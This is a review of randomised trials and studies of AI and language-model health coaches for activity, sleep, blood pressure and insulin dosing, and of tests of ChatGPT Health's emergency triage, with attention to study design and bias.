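An early trial from 2021 tested a voice coach and automated messages in cancer survivors. The review *Mobile Phone Messaging–Based Interventions to Improve Physical Activity in Patients With Cancer* (Cheng, Ho and colleagues, 2025) includes 28 of its participants, 14 who got tailored messages and 14 controls. Their average age was 62, and they had finished treatment at least three months earlier. A trial with groups of 14 can detect only a very large effect. If changes in daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,500, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1,900 steps either way, several times the average effect of most walking programmes. Small samples are common in this field. *mHealth technologies in research studying cardiovascular health in cancer* (Benzo, Gogineni and colleagues, 2025) found 14 studies, with 7 to 356 participants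 each.

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the best test so far of what a language model adds to an activity app, though it is small. It randomised 54 adults to one of two versions of an iPhone app for four weeks. Both versions had weekly exercise plans, activity tracking, notifications, and a garden on the lock screen that grew as people completed their plans. In one version, a chatbot called Beebo talked with users about their goals, helped them make and change plans, and wrote the notifications. In the other, users chose activities from a menu and got template notifications. All participants had already worn an Apple Watch for at least three months, so a new device can't explain the results.

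Across both groups, people took 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who exercised for at least 150 minutes a week rose from 36% to 72%. The increase in steps was an estimated 692 a day smaller in the chatbot group than in the other group, with a standard error of 432 and a 95% interval from about 1,540 fewer steps to 155 more. Despite the overall gains, the study therefore gives no sign that the chatbot helped, though it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

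Much of the gain seen with both versions may have come from the features they shared, or from being in a study. Participants gave long interviews, answered weekly surveys and received at least $126. Warmer weather may also have contributed, since the study ran in May and June and the baseline included colder months.

The chatbot did seem to change how people felt about exercise. Their belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 in the other group, and they spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the other group did. Jörke and colleagues suggest that such beliefs could help people stay active in the long run, but four weeks is too short to tell. In the Sweetch trial, greater engagement did not lead to better results. Beebo's gentle approach may also have had a drawback. Several users liked being able to shorten or move a workout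 without feeling guilty, but one felt that the chatbot was talking them out of exercising.

*Enhancing Physical Activity Among University Students in China* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit. For eight weeks, 30 students used a wearable and a coach built on the Doubao language model, while 30 others used only a wearable. The coached students gained 557 more steps a day and about nine more minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise a week. The trial was quasi-randomised, meaning students were not assigned fully at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and the journal that received it stopped considering it in September 2025.

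Other trials are testing similar coaches. Stanford University (2026) describes a coach in its My Heart Counts app that uses a language model to adapt messages to how ready a person is to change. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial in Australia of an activity assistant that combines machine learning with an app.

### Sleep

There is less evidence on sleep coaches. *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) presents HealthGuru, a chatbot that combines wearable data, information about the user's circumstances and theories of behaviour change. According to *Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching*, HealthGuru, which uses a contextual bandit and Oura data, improved sleep in an eight-week study.

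SleepScore's app, which is not known to use a language model, was tested in a randomised trial of people with mild to moderate sleep problems. It tracks sleep with sound waves from the phone and gives tailored advice on habits and thoughts that interfere with sleep. Sleep Review reports that users rated their sleep as better after 6 and 12 weeks, and that Germany's public insurers now pay for the programme. Self-ratings are a reasonable measure of whether people feel they sleep well, but people who know they are being treated may give higher ratings.

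Wearable data would not fully solve this problem, because watches record much of the time people lie awake in bed as sleep. Suppose a coach persuades Ruth to go to bed half an hour earlier, and she lies awake for that extra half hour. A watch that detects only half of that wakefulness would record 15 more minutes of sleep. A trial of bedtime advice could therefore show a benefit even if nobody slept longer. Polysomnography would avoid this error, but repeating it for every participant would be expensive.

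### The trial of Oura's coach

A Finnish trial measures changes in the body that Oura's ring can only estimate. In *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness*, Pentikäinen, Strömmer and colleagues (2026) planned to randomise 165 inactive adults aged 30 to 65 to three groups of 55 for 12 weeks. All participants wear the ring. One group receives only the ring and is supposed to keep its activity unchanged. Another does supervised interval training twice a week. The third uses Oura Advisor, the company's LLM coach, which can store what users tell it. For the trial, the company instructed the coach to encourage two to three hours of moderate exercise a week.

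The main outcomes are VO2 max, measured in a laboratory, and arterial stiffness. To measure stiffness, staff time how fast the pulse wave travels between the neck and the groin, because it moves faster through stiffer arteries. The researchers expect coaching to slow it by 0.4 metres per second, but people differ with a standard deviation of 1.4. A simple comparison would need 193 people per group. Each person's first measurement predicts the second well, with a correlation of 0.86 in a pilot study, so taking it into account reduces the number needed to:

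193 × (1 − 0.86²) = 50

The researchers added 10% to the sample size to allow for dropouts. If the correlation turned out to be 0.75, the trial would need 94 people per group, so it could easily miss a real effect of the expected size.

The researchers, several of whom work for Oura, began recruiting in October 2024 and expected to finish collecting data in early 2026. When they published the protocol in August 2026, they were still processing the data and had no results to report.

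Everyone in the trial has a ring, so the trial can show the effect of adding coaching. But it can't show that the coaching has to be personal or come from an LLM, because one group is encouraged to exercise and the other is told not to change. A printed sheet recommending three brisk walks a week might also have produced a difference.

### Typical effects, dropout and bias

Cheng and colleagues pooled 13 randomised trials of phone messages for people with cancer, with 777 participants. The messages increased device-measured activity by 0.37 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. The effect on steps was not significant, and the reviewers detected no effect on activity at later follow-up. They judged four of the trials to be at high risk of bias and the other nine to be at low risk or to raise only some concerns. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a 2026 review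 of a wider range of coaches, also finds mixed results, somewhat more favourable for short-term changes in behaviour.

Ekwunife and colleagues found 11 studies of AI programmes for diabetes prevention, of which only the Sweetch trial was randomised. Companies had developed the programmes in ten of the 11. The reviewers rated five studies as good, three as fair and three as poor, using a different checklist for each type of study. A study without a comparison group could therefore be rated good without being able to show what caused the weight loss.

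Dropout can distort such studies badly. In one of those rated good, users of the Lark app had lost 4.1% of their weight after 12 months, but only 414 of the 3,933 participants supplied a weight then. If the others had lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.4%. People who weigh themselves after a year are likely to be those who expect to have lost weight, so the true average is probably between the two figures. All the researchers were Lark employees.

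### Separating the device, the attention and the tailoring

A person who gets a watch and a coach may become more active for several reasons. Seeing a step count can be enough to make someone walk more. Regular messages act as reminders and can make people feel that someone is keeping an eye on them. Tailoring has an effect of its own only if the advice works better because it fits the person. A trial that gives both groups the same watch, and only one group the coach, controls for the effect of the step count but can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of regular messages.

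Trials of tailoring give every group about the same number of messages. In a six-month study in rural India, Ekwunife and colleagues sent 1,048 adults two WhatsApp messages a week, either personalised by AI or the same for everyone. Personalising the messages made no difference to body mass index, and the odds of exercising for 30 minutes a day were the same in both groups. The study was not randomised, so a difference between the groups at the start could have hidden a benefit. In the PEARL trial, learned messages also no longer had a significant advantage over random ones in the second month.

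Newer trials apply this design to language models. In a Stanford pilot listed on Syfrah, a clinical trial listings website, 50 people get a daily text for 14 days, either personalised by an LLM or generic. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) reports a 30-day trial of five ways to produce a daily message: random selection, a contextual bandit, an LLM, an LLM that also sees earlier messages and responses, and a bandit that picks the type of message for an LLM to write. Comparing these could show whether any benefit comes from choosing the right kind of message or from wording it for the individual.

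*Supplementary Information C*, a set of trial summaries from a review, describes a comparison of two versions of a chatbot called Exerbot, one of which used social cues such as humour. After a week, users of that version had increased their daily steps by 301 more than users of the plainer version (95% interval −2 to 604).

| Groups compared | What the difference measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
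| Device or no device | The device, including the effect of seeing one's own data | None of the trials in this section |
| Device with or without a coach | Attention, exercise goals and tailoring together | Xu and colleagues; the Oura trial |
| Same app with or without an LLM | Conversation and text written by the LLM | Jörke and colleagues |
| Tailored or generic messages | Tailoring | The WhatsApp study in India; the Stanford pilot |
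| Sociable or plain chatbot | Social manner | Exerbot |

Many trials change several things at once. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* discusses one that assigned 225 adults with prediabetes to either a Mediterranean diet or a diet selected by an algorithm to limit their glucose after meals. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 0.16 percentage points on the personalised diet and by 0.08 on the Mediterranean diet. But the personalised group also used a glucose monitor linked to an app and had repeated contact with the programme, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the algorithm.

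A trial with four groups can separate the effects of the watch, the messages and the tailoring. In an invented example, people without a watch average 6,000 steps a day, people with a watch 6,500, people with a watch and generic messages 6,800, and people with a watch and tailored messages 6,900. The watch adds 500 steps, the messages 300 and the tailoring 100. A company that compared only the last group with the first could truthfully report that its "personalised coaching system" added 900 steps.

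Comparing tailored messages with generic ones is a fair test only if the generic ones are good. If they are dull or badly timed, the tailored messages will do better for reasons unrelated to how well they fit the person. A yoked control group avoids this problem because each person in it gets the messages that the system chose for someone in the tailored group, at the same times. Researchers would have to remove some messages for safety, such as a suggestion to run sent to someone with an injured knee.

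Stanford chose a crossover design for My Heart Counts, so each person gets both kinds of coaching in random order. This design needs fewer participants because it compares people with themselves. It suits effects that fade quickly, so it is a poor test of coaching meant to build a habit.

The main obstacle to measuring the effect of tailoring is the number of participants needed. If changes in daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,500, a trial needs about 120 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 900 steps in the example. To have the same chance of detecting the 100 steps due to tailoring, it needs about 9,800 per group.

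## Trials in people treated for high blood pressure or diabetes

Trials in patients can measure results that doctors already use to guide treatment, such as blood pressure and glucose. At Northwestern University, Stephen Persell and colleagues ran an early trial of an AI coach for adults whose blood pressure was too high.

According to its registration, Northwestern University's *Smart Hypertension Control Study* gave all 333 participants a home blood pressure monitor, a tracking app and a sheet on how to respond to different readings. Half also got a coaching app from Lark. The coaching app reminded them to measure their blood pressure and take their medicines, responded to readings that were out of range, and encouraged changes in diet, exercise, sleep and stress.

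After six months, systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) had fallen from 140.6 to 132.3 mm Hg with the coach and from 141.8 to 135.0 without it. Parlakyıldız and Koçak (2026), in *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health*, give the adjusted difference as −2.0 mm Hg, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 0.8. The trial did not show that the coach lowered blood pressure, but a useful effect remains possible. A fall of 5 mm Hg reduces heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 10%, so a fall of 2 mm Hg might prevent roughly 4% of them.

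Healio's *Coaching app similar to tracking app for hypertension control* (2020) reports that the coached group became more confident about controlling their blood pressure, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. They did not report taking their medicines more reliably, and their weight was no different. Persell had grants from Omron, which made the monitors.

### Why the comparison group needs a monitor too

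Blood pressure fell by 8.3 mm Hg in people who had the coach, and by most of that amount in people who had only the monitor and the tracking app. Without this comparison group, the coach would have appeared to cause the whole fall.

Persell and colleagues thought that part of it was regression to the mean, the same effect that brings Ruth's resting heart rate back to normal after an unusual morning. Suppose people's true averages vary around 130 mm Hg with a standard deviation of 12, and a single reading differs from a person's true average with a standard deviation of 8. If someone's reading is 145, the best estimate of their true average is

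130 + 15 × 12² / (12² + 8²) = 140

The next reading will then be about 5 mm Hg lower on average, even if nothing has changed. Any untreated comparison group would show this drop, with or without monitors. The comparison group still needs monitors because measuring may itself help, which is also why both groups in a trial of an activity coach need a watch. People who see a high reading may take their tablets more reliably or go back to the doctor.

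I.M. Matters' *App-enabled device no better than standard device for self-measuring blood pressure* (2022) describes a much larger trial that also gave everyone a monitor. Researchers randomised 2,101 patients to a standard monitor or one connected to a smartphone app. Blood pressure fell by about 11 mm Hg in both groups. MDedge adds that 44% of the app group shared readings with their doctors, compared with 48% of the standard group. The app mainly tracked readings, so the trial provides little evidence about coaching, but it does show that blood pressure can fall this much without an app.

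### Newer blood pressure trials

Three German trials had very different results. *Effect of a digital blood pressure coach on hypertension management* (Beger, Rüegger and colleagues, 2025) tested Manoa, a chatbot that guides home measurement and coaches people on exercise, diet and relaxation. *A Smartphone-Guided Digital Health Application for Hypertension* (Zietzer, Düsing and colleagues, 2025) tested the Vantis app in the HELP trial. *App-based multimodal lifestyle-intervention for essential hypertension (HYPE)* (Beger, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) tested an app from the company Oviva.

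| Trial | People | Length | Monitor in the comparison group | Systolic fall with the app, mm Hg | Systolic fall without it, mm Hg | Adjusted or reported difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persell and colleagues | 333 randomised, 297 completed | 6 months | Supplied | 8.3 | 6.8 | −2.0 (−4.9 to 0.8) |
| Manoa | 309 with high systolic pressure at the start | 4 months | Not supplied | 15.2 | 15.0 | −0.2 (−3.9 to 3.5) |
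| HELP | 98 | 13 weeks | Supplied | 12.4 | 7.1 | −5.5 (−9.8 to −1.3) |
| HYPE | 139 | 12 weeks | Participants had their own | 11.2 | 2.5 | −8.5 (−11.0 to −5.9) |

The Manoa trial shows a clear sign of regression to the mean. Blood pressure fell by about 15 mm Hg in people who started with high pressure, but rose in those who started with normal pressure, by 4.0 mm Hg with the app and 6.5 mm Hg without it. HYPE chose participants by their average home reading over several days, which is much steadier than a single reading. This probably helps explain why its comparison group improved so little.

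HYPE's app may really have worked better. It had people track their meals, weight and activity, and recommended a diet low in salt and carbohydrate. Those who used it lost 2.9% more of their body weight than the others, which should lower blood pressure. However, participants knew which group they were in and reported their own weight and blood pressure, so someone who wanted the app to succeed might have measured three times and entered the lowest reading. Participants were also unusually persistent, since 7,371 people completed the first online questionnaire and only 139 entered the trial.

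In HELP, clinic staff took the readings, but at the final visit they knew who had the app. Doctors strengthened blood pressure medicines for 22% of the comparison group and 8% of the app group, so extra medicine is unlikely to explain the app's advantage. The apps' makers funded both HELP and HYPE, and most of HELP's researchers had received payments from Vantis.

In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (August 2026), Ong, Ang and colleagues pooled three trials of AI apps for high blood pressure and found an average reduction of 3.2 mm Hg (95% interval 0.9 to 5.5), which they rated as low-certainty evidence. Nearly half of the 621 people came from Persell's trial. The others were in either a salt-reduction programme that also used genetic profiles or a small trial of remote exercise training. The pool included none of the three German trials, and adding Manoa's result would have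 made the average reduction smaller. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management*, a review from September 2026, found mixed results among the five chatbot studies that reported blood pressure.

Blood pressure coaches that use language models have hardly been tested in randomised trials. Only one of the 31 heart and circulation trials in Ong and colleagues' review tested an LLM, and that LLM helped doctors with assessments. Jelic, Sesto and colleagues (*Evaluating the Clinical Effectiveness and Patient Experience*, 2025) studied Megi, a chatbot built on OpenAI's models that 5,136 people used through messaging apps. Half were still using it after a year, an unusually high share for a health app. Users' blood pressure was lower in the last two weeks of reporting than in the first two, and people who used Megi for longer had larger reductions.

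But the study had no comparison group. People often start measuring when their blood pressure is high, and their doctors may have changed their medicines in the meantime. People may also be more willing to keep reporting good readings than bad ones, which could explain the link with length of use.

Better home readings may not help much unless someone acts on them. Manoa told people to see a doctor if their average home pressure was 135 or higher, yet its users averaged only 0.3 extra visits before the final appointment, compared with 0.1 in the other group. Their medicine doses barely changed. Beger and colleagues suspect that people saw no need to go early because they already had an appointment. They contrast Manoa with an app that lowered blood pressure in a randomised trial. That app was connected to doctors' practices and sent patients medication recommendations based on their home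 readings and the doctor's instructions.

### How an insulin advisor works out a dose

Insulin advisors recommend changes to the treatment itself. Many people with diabetes take a long-acting, or basal, insulin once a day to keep glucose steady overnight and between meals. Glucose before breakfast is a good guide to whether this dose is right. Too small a dose leaves glucose high, while too large a dose can lower it enough to cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness.

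The system reads recent glucose levels and the doses the person took. It looks for a pattern, compares it with a goal, and recommends a dose change within fixed limits. A stop rule prevents an increase when glucose has been low.

*Insulin dose adjustment policy for certified diabetes care and education specialists* describes a policy that lets staff treating young people with type 1 diabetes change insulin doses by up to 10–20% or 1 unit. In this hypothetical example, which is not dosing advice, 16-year-old Leo takes 20 units of basal insulin. His clinician has set a glucose goal of 80 to 130 mg/dL before breakfast and a maximum dose of 24 units.

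Leo's last three readings are 168, 154 and 161. The software first checks that he took his insulin on all three days, because high glucose after a missed dose does not show that the dose is too small. It then checks for low readings and finds none. The average is 161, which is above the goal, so it recommends an increase of 10%:

20 × 1.10 = 22 units

If his glucose is still high some days later, another 10% increase would bring the dose to 24 units after rounding. The software can't raise the dose further without his clinician.

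Suppose the readings had been 190, 62 and 180. Their average is 144, so a system that used only the average would raise the dose and make another low reading more likely. The system therefore has to apply the stop rule first. In this example, the rule cuts the dose by 10% after any reading below 70, which brings it to 18 units.

The limit on each change also reduces the harm from bad data. If Leo typed 610 instead of 161, his average would jump to 311, but a 20% limit would hold the dose increase to 4 units. Small steps are sensible with a glucose sensor too, because its readings are often off by around 10%.

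Advice for type 1 diabetes is usually more complicated, because people also need insulin for each meal. A system may find from two weeks of data that glucose is often low at three in the morning but high after breakfast. It would then recommend less insulin overnight and more with breakfast. To do this well, it also needs a record of what the person ate.

### The voice-based insulin trial

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, tested an advisor on an Amazon smart speaker. The AI handled the conversation, and dose changes followed fixed rules based on published guidelines. A clinician chose the starting dose, the glucose goal and the instructions for changing the dose. The patient then talked to the speaker for about two minutes a day, reporting their glucose and insulin and hearing what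 dose to take.

The researchers randomised 39 adults with type 2 diabetes to this system or usual care for eight weeks, and analysed the 32 who completed enrolment. At eight weeks, 81% of the voice group had reached their glucose goal, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. The median time to the right dose was 15 days with the system and more than 56 days without it. Fasting glucose fell by 46 mg/dL in the voice group and rose by 23 mg/dL in the usual-care group.

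The main reason for these large differences may have been how often the dose changed. The voice group averaged 7.3 automated dose changes, compared with 1.6 dose changes in the usual-care group. Patients in usual care averaged only 1.3 clinic visits, so most had few chances to get a new dose. Earlier studies had found that patients can adjust insulin safely using written instructions, and a paper chart with the same rules might have worked nearly as well, but the trial did not include one.

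The voice group had 11 episodes of mildly low glucose, and the system lowered the dose after each. The usual-care group recorded 10 but may have missed some, because their logs were less complete. Nobody in either group had a severe episode, but with only 16 people using the system, the true risk of one over eight weeks could still be as high as 17%. The team developed the software without outside funding, and Amazon took no part in the study.

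### ADVICE4U and later insulin trials

The ADVICE4U trial was a harder test because it compared software with physicians who adjusted insulin intensively. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports 108 participants aged 10 to 21, half in each group, though another review gives a total of 122. All had type 1 diabetes and used an insulin pump, which delivers insulin through the day with extra doses at meals. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the software used their past glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake.

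The main outcome was time in range, the share of the day that glucose is within a target range, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL. After six months, the software was noninferior to the physicians at keeping glucose in range and avoiding low glucose, and the patients using it had fewer severe adverse events. Matching intensive management by specialists is stronger evidence than beating occasional clinic visits. But the developers have not fully disclosed the algorithm, and the trial tested it only with insulin pumps.

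Results for people who inject insulin several times a day are less consistent. In a 2025 trial, *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, 84 adults with type 1 diabetes used either an app that recommended new doses each week or a calculator whose settings did not adapt. HbA1c fell from 8.6% in both groups to 8.1% with the app and 8.5% with the calculator. Everyone had the same kind of glucose sensor, so the sensor can't explain the difference.

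*Utility and precision evidence of technology* covers an earlier three-month trial of 80 people that found no significant improvement in time in range or HbA1c. Another system, ABC4D, adjusts each person's mealtime doses based on what happened after similar past meals. In a trial that analyzed 33 people, it did no better than an ordinary calculator, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review from October 2026.

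| System | People | Compared with | Result | Severe low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-based advisor | 32 adults analysed, type 2 | Usual care | 81% reached the goal, against 25% | None in either group |
| ADVICE4U | 108 aged 10–21, type 1 | Physicians | Noninferior for time in range | Fewer severe adverse events of all kinds with the software |
| Weekly dose app | 84 adults, type 1 | Calculator that does not adapt | HbA1c lower by 0.40 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.75) | None reported |
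| ABC4D | 33 adults analysed, type 1 | Calculator that does not adapt | Time in range changed by +0.1 points, against +1.9; not significant | The review judged the system safe |
| iNCDSS | Adults with type 2 | Physicians | Daytime time in range 72.0%, against 69.6%; not significant | None in either group |

The last row comes from *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a 2025 trial. Overnight time in range also did not differ significantly, at 84.9% with the software and 81.6% with physicians.

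### Twin Precision Treatment

Twin Precision Treatment, from the company Twin Health, aims to get people with type 2 diabetes to a normal glucose level with fewer medicines. Its software uses glucose data, wearable data and food logs to build a "digital twin", a model of one person that predicts how their glucose will respond to a meal. It then recommends foods, activity, sleep and breathing exercises. The program also includes human support.

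The company has an open-label randomised trial, meaning that patients and staff know who gets the programme. *Personalized nutrition in type 2 diabetes remission* reports early results and describes the trial as ongoing. *One-year outcomes of a digital twin intervention for type 2 diabetes* is a much larger study of paying customers, with no comparison group. Among 1,853 people who completed a year, HbA1c fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and 89% got below 7%. The average number of diabetes medicines fell from 1.9 to 0.5.

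Dropout does not explain this result, because the share of people who got below 7% would still be 83% even if all 132 who left had failed to do so. Regression to the mean is also unlikely to produce such a large fall while people are taking fewer medicines. The programme as a whole probably helped many of these customers, but it is unknown how much the digital twin contributed. They lost an average of 4.8 kg, and people who get a glucose sensor, a diet and regular support might lose that much without a predictive model.

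The customers also chose the programme, so they may have been more willing than most patients to change their diet. An earlier study by Shamanna, Dharmalingam and colleagues (2021), *Retrospective study of glycemic variability, BMI, and blood pressure in diabetes patients*, also excluded nine people who had not followed the programme, leaving 64. Several of the researchers worked for Twin Health. *Reducing bias and enhancing equity in AI-enabled precision nutrition* notes that the developers did not describe any correction for errors in the glucose readings and food logs. If someone leaves a biscuit out of the log, the model may attribute the rise in glucose to the rest of the meal.

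### Who approves the advice

A clinician can approve each dose, or approve the rules in advance and let the patient follow them, as with the voice-based advisor. Its clinicians could see the data at any time and changed the settings for four of the 16 patients, once each. Three of the changes were to limits such as the glucose goal or maximum dose, and the fourth was a dose increase.

Requiring a clinician to approve every dose change would slow treatment. If each of the voice group's 7.3 changes per patient had waited three days for approval, patients would have spent about 22 of the 56 days on a dose that the system had already recommended changing. Busy clinicians might also start approving recommendations without reading them closely.

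A clinician may know something that the software's rules do not cover. Suppose an infection raises a patient's glucose for a week and the software increases the insulin to match. Once the patient recovers, the higher dose may be too much, and a stop rule that relies on glucose alone will react only after a low reading. A clinician who knew about the infection could plan ahead to lower the dose.

Lifestyle apps need less supervision because their advice usually carries less immediate risk. In HYPE, people followed the app's instructions by themselves, with one support call in the first two weeks and help on request, while their doctors continued to manage their medicines. The app's role and the doctor's are harder to separate when the advice works, because someone who loses weight and cuts down on salt may need less blood pressure medicine, and a low-carbohydrate diet can make an existing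 insulin dose too large.

Patients who receive advice directly decide whether to follow it. In the ABC4D trial, patients accepted 78.7% of the mealtime doses the software recommended, compared with 93.5% of those from the ordinary calculator, and they made larger cuts to the software's doses. Rejecting or reducing doses may have protected some patients from a bad recommendation, but it also means the trial tested a mixture of the software's doses and the patients' own.

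## When the advisor should send someone to a doctor

In the insulin trials, a clinician was responsible for each patient before the software recommended a dose. Most users of consumer advisors have no clinician watching their data, so the software has to detect when they need one and indicate how soon. It can under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than the person needs, such as a routine appointment for a heart attack, or over-triage, which means recommending more urgent care than necessary and causing worry and wasted time and money.

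### How escalation works

The simplest safeguard is a fixed danger threshold. Ordinary software compares each reading with a limit, such as a resting heart rate above 120 beats per minute for ten minutes, and a language model cannot change the result. *VitalAgent* (2026) describes a research prototype that runs fixed rules and a specialised heart-signal model on every stretch of data. The prototype calls a language model only when a simple check finds a possible abnormality. Its developers say their results do not show that the task needs a language model.

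After an alarming reading, the system can ask about symptoms. In *VitalDiagnosis* (2026), a design for people with chronic diseases, an unusual reading starts a short question-and-answer session that takes the patient's history into account. Questions are useful only if their answers could change the advice. The system also needs a rule for when someone doesn't reply, and it shouldn't assume they have no symptoms, because they may have fainted.

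An advisor should not answer some questions itself, such as whether to stop taking a heart medicine. When Google's Ask Coach couldn't answer a question, it explained why, but a person with a symptom also needs to know where to go and how soon. The advisor should tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance now, not just that it can't diagnose them. If every reply contains a referral, people learn to skip it.

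In a clinical programme, the software can also send the case to a clinician, with the readings, their times and the patient's answers. This works only if someone is on duty. If a nurse reads messages at 9 a.m., an alert sent at 2 a.m. waits seven hours, so the software still has to tell the patient what to do in the meantime.

*LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) describes a system that marks each message as urgent or not urgent, based on trends and user-set thresholds, and gives urgent messages an extra quality check before sending them. The extra check could stop some false alarms, but it can't catch an emergency that the system has marked as not urgent.

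### A fast heart rate with and without chest pain

Suppose Ruth is on the sofa at nine in the evening and her watch has shown a heart rate of 104 for 20 minutes. That is 16 standard deviations above her usual 56, so chance can't explain it, but the size of the increase doesn't show how urgent the problem is.

Someone with a sore throat and a mild fever who otherwise feels well can probably rest, drink something and check again later, and call a doctor if their heart rate stays high. Someone with chest pain needs emergency care, even if their heart rate is 58, because the symptom matters far more than the reading. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) advises people with chest pain or shortness of breath to seek care directly and not to rely on a chatbot alone.

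Emergency departments have the same difficulty. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, point out that staff often start with a brief complaint and a few vital signs. The urgency can then depend on when the symptoms began, whether they are getting worse, which illnesses the patient has and which medicines they take. The paper cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff misjudged the urgency of 32.2%. Staff set the urgency too low in 3.3% of all visits, so about nine in ten errors were overestimates.

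### The test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well it judged urgency. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 23 February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. They gave ChatGPT all 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses. They told ChatGPT to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first.

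Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. In half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table gives the results for the other half.

| Correct answer | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
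| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 come from four vignettes about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The 16 conditions changed details about the patient but not the illness, so the 64 responses contain much less information than responses to 64 different emergencies would. One of the journal's reviewers made the same objection.

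The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health was right in all 128 responses. Across all six illnesses it missed 33 of 192, or about one in six, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. Real users would have a different mix of illnesses, so none of these figures is an error rate for them.

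The misses still matter because the explanations often included the warning signs. In one asthma response, ChatGPT described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

Adding measurements reduced over-triage from 95% to 34% among people who could stay at home. In emergencies, under-triage was 47% without measurements and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All five ketoacidosis misses occurred when measurements were included, and the patient's stable results were described as reassuring in several explanations.

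The asthma patient had a heart rate of 102 and the ketoacidosis patient 104, the same as Ruth's on the sofa. A threshold of 120 would have missed both patients, while lowering it to 100 would have caught them but also flagged many people who had only a fever.

### Suicide-crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner for 988, the US crisis line, when someone describes thoughts of suicide. Researchers tested seven such scenarios, each in two versions and under 16 conditions, which produced 224 responses. The banner appeared in only 41 of them, all from four of the 14 scenario versions. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message gave only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included normal test results.

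The alerts are better described as inconsistent than as "inverted relative to clinical risk", the phrase in Mount Sinai's announcement. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had considered a method, 23 of 96 (24%) when the thoughts were active without a method, and 2 of 32 (6%) when they were passive. In a published reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy also reports no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

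The written advice could be right even when the banner was missing. In two mental health scenarios with a single correct answer, one about passive suicidal thoughts and one about psychosis, ChatGPT recommended too low a level of care in 1 of 64 responses. But showing a crisis line is still a good use for a fixed rule, because normal blood tests are no reason to leave it out.

A system can't rely on the model's stated confidence to decide when to involve a clinician. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases in which a chatbot recommended too little urgency for an emergency, all with high stated confidence. A rule that referred only low-confidence answers to a clinician would have missed all 23. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was also a poor guide, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

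### The dispute over the test format

OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people use the product, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). A spokesperson said ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions.

A reviewer raised a similar point before publication. Ramaswamy replied that fixed answer letters made the scoring reproducible, but accepted that they could hide the hedged advice a chatbot would normally give. Ramaswamy also argued that real users write less clearly than the vignettes, so error rates in real use would probably be at least as high.

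In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format affects the results. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the basic version of all 60 vignettes, both with the original prompt and rewritten in a patient's words. For the rewritten vignettes, they asked for either an ordinary reply or a single letter. A doctor checked the rewrites, and two language models sorted the ordinary replies into the four levels.

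The next table shows how often the answer was to go to the emergency department now. A range means the two language models sorted some replies differently.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original study | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free text | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
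| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
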